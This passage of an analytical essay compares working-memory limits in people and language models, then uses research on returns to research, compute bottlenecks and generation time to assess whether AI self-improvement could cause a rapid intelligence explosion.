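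Some theories also hold that a small store is an advantage. David Dirlam calculated in 1972 that people can search their memories fastest if they arrange them in groups of three or four. Suppose someone has 10,000 things in memory, sorted into groups within groups, and looks through each group one member at a time. With groups of c members, there are about log 10,000/log c levels, and each takes (c + 1)/2 looks on average. The search therefore takes about 17 looks with groups of four and 22 with groups of ten. But the advantage disappears if the searcher can check a whole group at once.

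Yaakov Kareev suggested that small samples help people notice patterns. If two things go together, more than half of small samples will show a stronger connection than the true one, so someone who considers only about seven cases at a time is more likely to spot it. Critics pointed out that such a person will also see more connections that aren't there.

The best-known theory of this kind is about how children learn language. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences with clauses inside clauses. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he began by wiping its memory every three or four words, which forced it to learn simple patterns first. *Smarter than the Average Primate* mentions that researchers have argued fiercely about whether this applies to the real world. In 1999, Douglas Rohde and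 David Plaut reported that similar networks learned at least as well without the restriction. Elman also relaxed the limit as training went on, so even in his experiment the finished network had its full memory.

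## Whether machines face the same limit on working memory

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, meaning it could take that many words or parts of words into account at once. In 2024 Google began offering developers a version of Gemini with a context window of a million tokens, which is nine doublings in about four years. If the context window does for a language model what working memory does for a person, doubling a machine's working memory from five items to ten is not very hard.

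But the size of the window tells us only how much a model can hold, not how well it can use items together.

### How a language model uses its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that treats a text as a row of positions with one token at each. The network is a stack of layers, and in every layer a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes how attention works. The current position assigns a score to each earlier one. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the current position receives a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately with their own scores.

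For a text of n tokens, one attention head computes n(n + 1)/2 scores, because it scores each token against itself and every earlier token. A thousand tokens require about 500,000 scores, and a million require about 500 billion. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of scores. Other parts of the network do a fixed amount of work per token, so total computation grows more slowly than the number of scores when the text is short, but attention accounts for most of the computation once the text is long enough.

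A language model writes its answer one token at a time. The computer stores the numbers that attention needs from every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them for each new one. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a review of memory in brains and AI, treats the context window as a language model's working memory and the cache as the physical form of that memory.

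*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that psychologists use "working memory" to mean selecting items, keeping them active and changing them, as well as storing them. By that standard, the ordinary context window is only a "passive, read-only buffer".

A model can make up for some of this by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps join the context and can inform the ones that follow. To multiply 47 by 86, the model can write that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and that 47 times 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. The context then works like a notepad that the model can add to but not erase from.

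### Holding items and relating them

Language models are much better than people at holding items in memory. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average. Every model repeated twenty without a mistake, even small ones with eight billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The models also came close to perfect scores on the other nine tests.

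The comparison overstates the models' working memory, because the digits stay in their context. A person who could keep looking at the list would do just as well. When Wang and colleagues told the models to imitate people with limited memories, most scores became hardly more humanlike. Letting a model save notes in only four slots and then removing the original text worked better, though the models still made different mistakes from people.

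Relating items can be much harder than looking them up. Anyone with a contract in front of them can quote clause 7, but working out what one party owes is difficult if ten clauses each change the effect of the others, even with the whole contract in view.

Attention is best suited to comparing two things at a time. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a single attention layer can efficiently check whether two numbers in a list add up to a multiple of a given number, but would have to be far larger to check for three. To relate more than two items, a model has to combine many comparisons over several layers or written steps.

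### The n-back test

Psychologists often use a task called n-back to test whether people can use what they are holding in working memory. A person sees a stream of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter n places earlier. In 3-back, the second K in K, R, T, K is a match. The person has to remember the last few letters in order and update them with each new letter.

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on this task and described itself as the first cognitive science study of such models' working memory capacity. GPT-3.5 did badly at 2-back and 3-back, and the study concluded that it had a limit of about three items, much like people. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) suggested that weak models may have misunderstood the instructions. They often made the mistakes one would expect if they were doing a different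 version of the task, such as comparing each letter with the one just before it instead of the one two back. Scores produced by such a misunderstanding are poor evidence of a model's memory capacity.

Gong, who had led the 2023 study, returned to the question with fifteen open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Misunderstanding the task explained little this time, as another version of the task fit a model's answers better than the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases. Performance still fell as n rose. Gong measured it with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, where zero means guessing. The median d′ was 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a model with those scores and no bias towards either answer would be right about 90, 68 and 60 per cent of the time.

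Most false alarms occurred when a letter repeated one near the target position. At 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79 per cent of letters that repeated the letter one or three places back, but for 4 per cent of other non-matches.

The letters were all still in the context, so the models' errors can't have come from losing them. Either attention went to the wrong letter, or it went to the right one and the others interfered with the answer. Gong found that when a model missed a true match at 2-back, its main attention heads had pointed away from the right letter only 16 per cent of the time. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could also tell true matches from near misses almost perfectly, so the model had computed the information it needed, even though its own answers barely separated the two.

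As a further check, Gong partly erased the identity of every earlier letter except the right one. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while focusing attention more sharply raised it by only 0.05. With the other letters suppressed, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. The method isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing in advance which letter is right, but the result is good evidence that interference causes the limit.

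Gong also trained tiny transformers on n-back from scratch. With a single layer, performance fell as n rose from 1 to 6. With a second layer and a suitable way of marking positions, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 across that range. The first layer can copy the letter from n places back into the current position, and the second can then compare it with the current letter. So transformers in general are not bound to fail at this task. The big models apparently never learned to do it this way while learning to predict text.

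None of Gong's fifteen models is recent, and GPT-2, the oldest, dates from 2019. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested did very well at n-back, but only up to 3-back.

### Old values that get in the way

A context that keeps everything also keeps outdated facts. If a patient's record lists successive blood pressures of 120, 128 and 125, only 125 is current, but the other two remain in the context.

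*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether models could report the last word they had seen in each of 46 categories, such as "landform" and "tools". Each category had a series of between 3 and 400 words, and the categories were mixed together. Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of words doubled. With fewer words, the wrong answers were mostly earlier words from the same category. Under the heaviest loads, models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

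Among 30 open models, the larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no significant difference. When Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and only asked about more categories, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with two categories to less than 5 per cent with all 46, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem.

Telling the models to forget the earlier words barely improved their scores. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange that made the earlier words look like part of a finished task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 words per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. In three out of four comparisons, models that reason before answering did no better than their ordinary versions.

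Wang and Sun contrast the models with people, citing psychological experiments in which recall of the latest value stops getting worse after a certain number of earlier ones. That comparison seems unfair to the models. At the highest setting, a person would have to follow 18,400 words in 46 categories, which nobody whose working memory holds about four chunks could do without notes. With notes the task is easy, because a table with 46 rows, in which each new word replaces the old one in its category, solves it perfectly. A model that can write and run a short program can make such a table.

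The experiments ended in May 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. Newer models may still make the same kind of mistake, because a model working on a long project will often have many old versions of the same plan in its context.

### Keeping something in mind without writing it down

People can also hold a thought that they haven't written or spoken. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to one. For 11 of the models, the total was less than 0.05 because they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close to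 one, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to zero when it was 1 to 30, so it probably hadn't picked a number either.

In another test, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It finished without contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues mainly blame the model's failure to keep to one object throughout the game. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, the model still finished only 27.5 per cent of games without a contradiction, so most of the failures must have had some other cause.

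Their third test is more convincing. The model is asked to think of four numbers, repeat the list, then move and discard numbers according to instructions. If it does this correctly, the last number left will match one it set aside earlier. Without written steps, the best model succeeded 26 per cent of the time and most succeeded less than 6 per cent. Among models that write out long reasoning first, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 97 per cent of the time, but o4-mini only 36 per cent.

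Huang and colleagues call written reasoning a way around the problem, and compare it to giving a calculator to a pupil who can't add. The comparison is fair if the question is whether models think like people. But the speed of takeoff depends on what an AI can do with its notes, and people don't do much science entirely in their heads either.

### How much attention can carry

Schnabel and colleagues have a theory of which problems should be hard for a transformer that answers immediately. They split the input into two parts at an arbitrary point. The transformer processes the first part without access to the second, so whatever the answer needs from the first part has to cross the split. In their model, the transformer can pass on a summary of *a* bits from the first part, and while processing the second part it can look up *b* tokens in the first, selecting each token separately.

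A problem is easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the cut falls, and hard if a or b has to grow with the input's length.

| Question about the input | What has to cross the cut | Easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Which item is in a given place? | One looked-up item | Easy |
| Are two strings identical? | One bit and one looked-up item | Easy |
| Does any earlier number, added to the last one, make a multiple of m? | One looked-up item | Easy |
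| Are there more ones than zeros? | A summary that grows with the logarithm of the length | Hard |
| Do any two earlier numbers, added to the last one, make a multiple of m? | With a fixed number of look-ups, a summary that grows in proportion to the length | Hard |
| Is there a route from A to B through a network of one-way links? | With a fixed number of look-ups, a summary that grows faster than the cube root of the number of links | Hard |

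Comparing two strings is easy because a single mismatch shows that they differ. In the third row, the last number determines exactly which numbers to look for, but in the fifth row, whether one earlier number is useful depends on which others are there. With a million numbers, there are about 500 billion pairs to consider.

Counting gives the simplest example of such a proof. Suppose a model must decide whether a string of 2k binary digits has more ones than zeros, and it receives only a summary of the first half along with the full second half. The first half can contain any number of ones from 0 to k. Suppose two first halves, one with i ones and the other with a larger number j, produce the same summary. If both are followed by the same second half, containing k − i ones, the first string has exactly k ones, which is not a majority, while the second has k + j − i, which is. The model receives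 the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer and gets one of them wrong. The summary therefore needs a different value for each of the k + 1 possible counts, which takes at least log₂(k + 1) bits.

This simple version ignores look-ups, but Schnabel and colleagues proved that allowing them hardly helps. Even if the number of look-ups grows almost as fast as the input, the summary must still grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

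Schnabel and colleagues gave the hard problems to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini without letting them write out their reasoning. With strings of 200 digits, none did better than guessing, even though the summary needs only 7 bits, which seems tiny for a network with billions of parameters. Most did well on the easy problems at every length. Similarly, the models were good at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones, but much worse at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

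Schnabel and colleagues infer that the models can accurately pass only a small, fixed amount of information across the cut. The design of a transformer allows for much more, and they don't know why the models fall short of it. They suggest that such a limit might even help models to generalise.

Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit. To count ones, a model can write a running tally after each digit, so each step needs only the latest tally and the next digit. Schnabel and colleagues proved that something similar works for every problem a computer can solve, with a summary of 2 bits and three look-ups per step. In their proof, the model imitates a simple computer called a Turing machine by repeatedly writing out its memory and current state. Each step changes the machine's memory in only one place, so very little information has to cross the cut.

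The drawback is that the number of steps may be impractically large. When the models had only about 250 words for their reasoning, they improved modestly and still failed on longer inputs. Without that limit, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, but sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens to solve one.

The theory also doesn't rule out going from five items to ten, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. A problem with ten items never needs more than ten look-ups.

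### Which human obstacles remain

Some likely reasons why human working memory is small don't apply to machines. A computer's size isn't limited by the birth canal, as a baby's head is, and its designers can make larger changes at once than evolution can.

Machine working memory needs chips and electricity, much as human working memory needs brain tissue and energy. Doubling a million-token window ten more times would make the cache about a thousand times larger and require about a million times as many attention scores. Unless researchers replace or simplify today's form of attention, cost will probably stop the windows growing at some point. But that limit applies to holding a billion tokens and has little to do with holding ten items.

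Interference, one proposed explanation of the human limit, is the closest match between people and machines. In a model, though, researchers can find where the interference occurs and suppress it to see what happens. They can also train a new model within months. A second layer removes the problem in a tiny network, so it would be surprising if solving it in a large one took centuries.

No result here suggests a barrier that would last nearly that long. The strongest remaining possibility is that some important problems need an enormous number of written steps. Some problems do, but they are hard for any computer, and holding ten items in mind instead of five would hardly make them easier.

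Less extreme problems could still slow AI research. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take less than two minutes, while 10 million take more than a day. If much of AI research consists of problems that need such long reasoning, each improvement will take more time and computing power than the size of the context window would suggest.

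## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the supply of research grows faster than the amount that each further improvement needs.

### The growth model

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the level of AI software. To give it a unit, suppose that A measures efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be research effort, the amount of work that goes into improving the software at a given moment. The speed of improvement is

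dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets how productive research is to begin with. The other two symbols matter more:

- λ is how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. The larger β is, the more past progress slows down future progress.

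Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If people supply a fixed amount of effort and β is above zero, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. To grow at a steady rate, a field therefore has to keep adding researchers.

This changes if AI can do all of the research, because a higher A then means more researchers. If they all run on a fixed stock of computing power, C, then R equals C × A. Putting this into the equation gives g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

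- If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates.
- If λ equals β, growth is exponential.
- If λ is less than β, growth fades.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Growth accelerates if this ratio is above one.

### Five years or a thousand

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Twice as many AI researchers then work on the second. They finish in 0.8 years if it needs 1.6 times as much research as the first, and in 1.2 years if it needs 2.4 times as much. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) years. When q is 0.8, the total stays below five years however many doublings there are.

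| Doublings | Rise in A | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.4 years | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 4.5 years | 10 years | 26 years |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 4.9 years | 20 years | 187 years |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 5.0 years | 30 years | about 1,180 years |

The returns to research are about 1.5 in the fast case and 0.8 in the slow one, so a modest difference in returns can separate an explosion from a rise that takes more than a millennium.

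But the later doublings take up most of that millennium. The first five take only about seven years even when progress is slowing, and nobody knows whether getting from human level to far beyond it would take five doublings or thirty. The total also depends on the starting pace. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long, and thirty doublings in the slow case would take just under a century.

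Another limitation is that A counts only how many AI researchers the computers can run, not how clever they are, so Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". He thinks of it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that worked better.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

Thorstad's objection that the easy ideas are found first is a claim that β is above zero, and economists have evidence for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate.

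This doesn't rule out an explosion, which only requires β to be smaller than λ. Moore's law is an example. Research effort rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, as Thorstad pointed out, so it doubled roughly every ten years, while the number of transistors doubled every two. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the returns to research equal the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's, so the returns here were about five. Ideas were getting harder to find the whole time, but progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown in step with the number of transistors.

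Chip factories take years to build, though. The faster route would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the hardware stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated the returns for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Their best data came from the research group Epoch AI and covered image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated the returns at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data a program needs to learn by trial and error,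 and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

The estimates for vision and chess happen to be very close to the two cases in the table. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last with returns of 1.4, and 1.19 times as long with returns of 0.8.

Eth and Davidson then raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4. They thought that better ways of using a trained model, such as software that links several copies together, might double the returns, and that entirely new abilities might double them again. But all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing fast, which let researchers run more experiments and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. Neither advantage would continue in a software explosion, so Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

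That range includes both sides of the dispute. Suppose the first doubling takes one year. With returns of 2, all the doublings fit into about three and a half years. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten take 1,023 years.

The range is also based more on judgement than on measurement. Counting researchers doesn't account for how good they are. The vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that could work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. The upward and downward adjustments are guesses about factors that could each change the answer. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and conclude only that an explosion seems "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

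They also point out that progress could be alarming at first even if it later slowed. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year before slowing down. They guess that the doubling time at the moment of full automation would be one or two months, compared with about six months when they wrote.

The returns would have to fall below one eventually, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why this should happen just above human level. They infer that an early arrival of AI able to do all AI research would make an explosion more likely, because researchers would have found fewer of the good ideas by then. The compute overhang argument instead suggested a sudden takeoff after a late arrival. Both arguments could be right, since the number of ideas left to find and the number of chips available are separate factors.

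### Whether experiments would hold research back

The growth model so far leaves out Erdil and Besiroglu's objection that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) added this shortage to the model and tried to measure how serious it is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

In their version, R depends on research labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, K. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory minimising its costs will use σ per cent more computing per researcher.

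Suppose that σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight. Then R = 2KL/(K + L). With one unit of each, R is 1. If K stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises R to 1.8 and a million times as much raises it to just under 2, so adding AI researchers alone can at most double the pace of research.

Once R reaches its ceiling, effort is effectively fixed again, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. In the fast case of the worked example, 2^β is 1.6, so ten doublings would take about 180 years instead of four and a half if the ceiling applied from the start.

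Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing, and growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, as before. When σ is below 1, growth accelerates permanently only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

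The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, these data give a σ of 2.58, well above the dividing line.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing too. They therefore divided each laboratory's research computing by the computing it used for training, which gives the number of full-scale experiments it could run. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run extra experiments.

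An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose salaries stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a laboratory responds by giving each researcher a hundred times as much computing. The laboratory seems very willing to replace labour with computing, and σ is 2. But suppose the largest models have also become a hundred times bigger. Each researcher can then run as many full-scale experiments as before, although each experiment now costs ten times as much, so the laboratory hasn't replaced any labour with computing and σ is zero.

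The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the data are too limited to resolve it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they admit. The first estimate isn't very secure either. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

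These results are also hard to apply to the future, because the laboratories in the data were adding computing faster than staff. A software explosion would add an enormous number of researchers to a fixed amount of computing, which no laboratory has tried.

A σ below 1 might also matter less than it first seems. In the example with equal weights, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from twice to about 500 times the original research effort. The higher ceiling would still eventually end the acceleration, but AI could be far beyond human ability by then.

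Forethought answers the objection by arguing that AI researchers would get more out of the computing they had. They could catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. But a one-off saving of this kind only raises the limit on progress. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest models.

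### How long it takes to go around the loop

The simple model also assumes that every improvement immediately puts more researchers to work. Under this assumption, accelerating growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, an improved AI can't do research until its training is finished, so the pace of growth also depends on generation time.

Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip around the loop takes and ΔAₙ the amount A gains on that trip. According to Ord, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the Tₙ have a finite sum and the ΔAₙ sum to infinity. No finite number of trips is enough, but if the Tₙ have a finite sum, infinitely many trips are finished by a finite date. Since the gains sum to infinity, A has passed every level by then.

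Singular growth requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite time. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A hundred trips take about five years and a million take about fourteen, but the total keeps growing without limit, so growth isn't singular, however large the gains are. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and adding the same small amount to A each time is enough to reach infinity. Ord concludes that singular growth depends mostly on shortening the loop, and hardly at all on getting more out of each trip.

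Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If it instead gains A² once a year, it never reaches infinity, but it still grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years.

In the worked example, suppose that each trip around the loop brings one doubling and that no trip can take less than a month. In the fast case, the first twelve doublings still take about 4.7 years in total. After that, A doubles once a month, and the thirtieth doubling ends after 6.2 years instead of 5. With a minimum of six months, it would end after about 16 years. So Ord's result rules out A becoming infinite in a finite time, but how much it lengthens a takeoff depends on how short each trip can get.

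Forethought considered the same problem, because training the most powerful models can take months. If software became thirty times more efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to train a more powerful model and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner. Repeating this would make training runs shorter and shorter. Companies would have good reason to do it, since a model that took months to train might be out of date when it was finished. But the minimum training time that Ord expects would eventually stop training runs from getting shorter.

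He also concludes that no estimate of returns over a few years, whether above or below one, can settle whether A would reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. Such estimates are still evidence about whether progress is accelerating now. But when returns are close to one, small measurement errors can reverse the forecast.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay in its equations, along with the gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of research. In that model, the delay helps determine how soon the feedback speeds up progress.

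### More researchers or more capable ones

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this can't be true of AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer-science students would have done it better.

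Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Improving only capability lets AI take over more tasks, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so the supply of AI labour never grows.

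To put this in the growth model, suppose that efficiency rises in proportion to A^η and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Let σ now stand for how easily one research task can replace another. The two conditions for an explosion are

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

In the simple model, η is 1 and AI already does every task, so the second condition disappears and the first becomes λ > β. Tadepalli's version also allows an explosion before AI can do every task, if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

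He then turned each condition into a ratio that he could estimate. Growth accelerates only if both ratios are above one. For efficiency, he estimated that the computing AI needs to do the same work falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the number of people at leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07.

He measured capability by METR's time horizon. If AI can do every research task up to a certain length, a longer horizon means it can do a larger share of them. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still done by people. After removing the contribution of more computing power to the trend, he got a ratio of 3.45. On these figures, AI's ability to do new research tasks is growing well over fast enough for an explosion, while its running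 costs are falling only barely fast enough.

The 95 per cent intervals are very wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure comes from combining published estimates, which are noisy and describe the past.

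Nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. One of his sources, based on the falling price of running openly available models, puts it at 3.2-fold a year. Another, which retrained old kinds of model with and without various innovations, puts it at only about 9 per cent a year. It found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, and were much larger in models trained with more computing.

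If those gains stopped once computing power stopped growing, the returns for efficiency would be about 0.1 and a software explosion would fade almost at once. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a new method that works best in large models would still be useful at today's scale. But it somewhat supports the worry that much past progress depended on a growing supply of chips.

Applying the various estimates to the worked example, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of one year, gives very different futures.

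| Estimate | Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's low end with hardware fixed | 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | about a billion years |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | about 950 years |
| Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.96 times | 8 years | 17 years |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
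| Forethought's high end with hardware fixed | 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Returns are very unlikely to stay constant over thirty doublings, so the extreme entries shouldn't be taken literally. In the middle row, returns of 1.07 technically produce an explosion, but its first ten doublings would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. The model could therefore understate the effect of such superhuman judgement, which some forecasts of an explosion rely on heavily.

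### How strong the loop is today

All these estimates describe what would happen once AI did most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the loop already is. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in too many ways.

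In their basic model, better software affects further progress in two ways. It makes the next improvement harder or easier to find, an effect represented by the factor A^(1−β) in the simple model. It also makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of this second effect is the effect of software on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. If this product is greater than β, progress accelerates by itself.

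They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

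So the loop has roughly 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain accelerating progress alone. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in the fast case of the worked example, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the last, as in the slow case. But that would happen only if laboratories stopped adding staff and computing. They are adding both, so AI progress can keep accelerating for now.

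The 9 per cent is also likely to change. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been rising, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of its AI development to AI. The loop would have to become about two-thirds stronger to cross the threshold. But it could weaken if research ran short of something AI can't supply, such as data, computing power or human judgement about which ideas to pursue.

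The exact numbers don't deserve much weight. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The threshold depends on an estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, and the 9 per cent depends on people's reports of how much AI helps them. An error of a few percentage points in either could reverse the conclusion.

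Even a loop above the threshold might not lead to a takeoff as defined here. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad abilities that most work requires. AI might become extremely good at optimising code that a computer can score automatically, and so speed up the development of AI that is even better at the same thing, while improving much more slowly at everything else. They would like AI companies to help measure the loop's strength by publishing how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

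## What the measured pace of AI progress shows

For AI's rise to take centuries or millennia more, progress would have to slow greatly, with each doubling of AI's abilities taking much longer than the last. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time. Researchers now have several years of measurements to check for either pattern, and AI companies have begun to publish some of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked for.

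### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the attempts that succeed. It then runs each AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If h is the AI's 50 per cent horizon, the curve puts its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours at

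1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the chance is 80 per cent when t is a quarter of h, so an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of four.

In January, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

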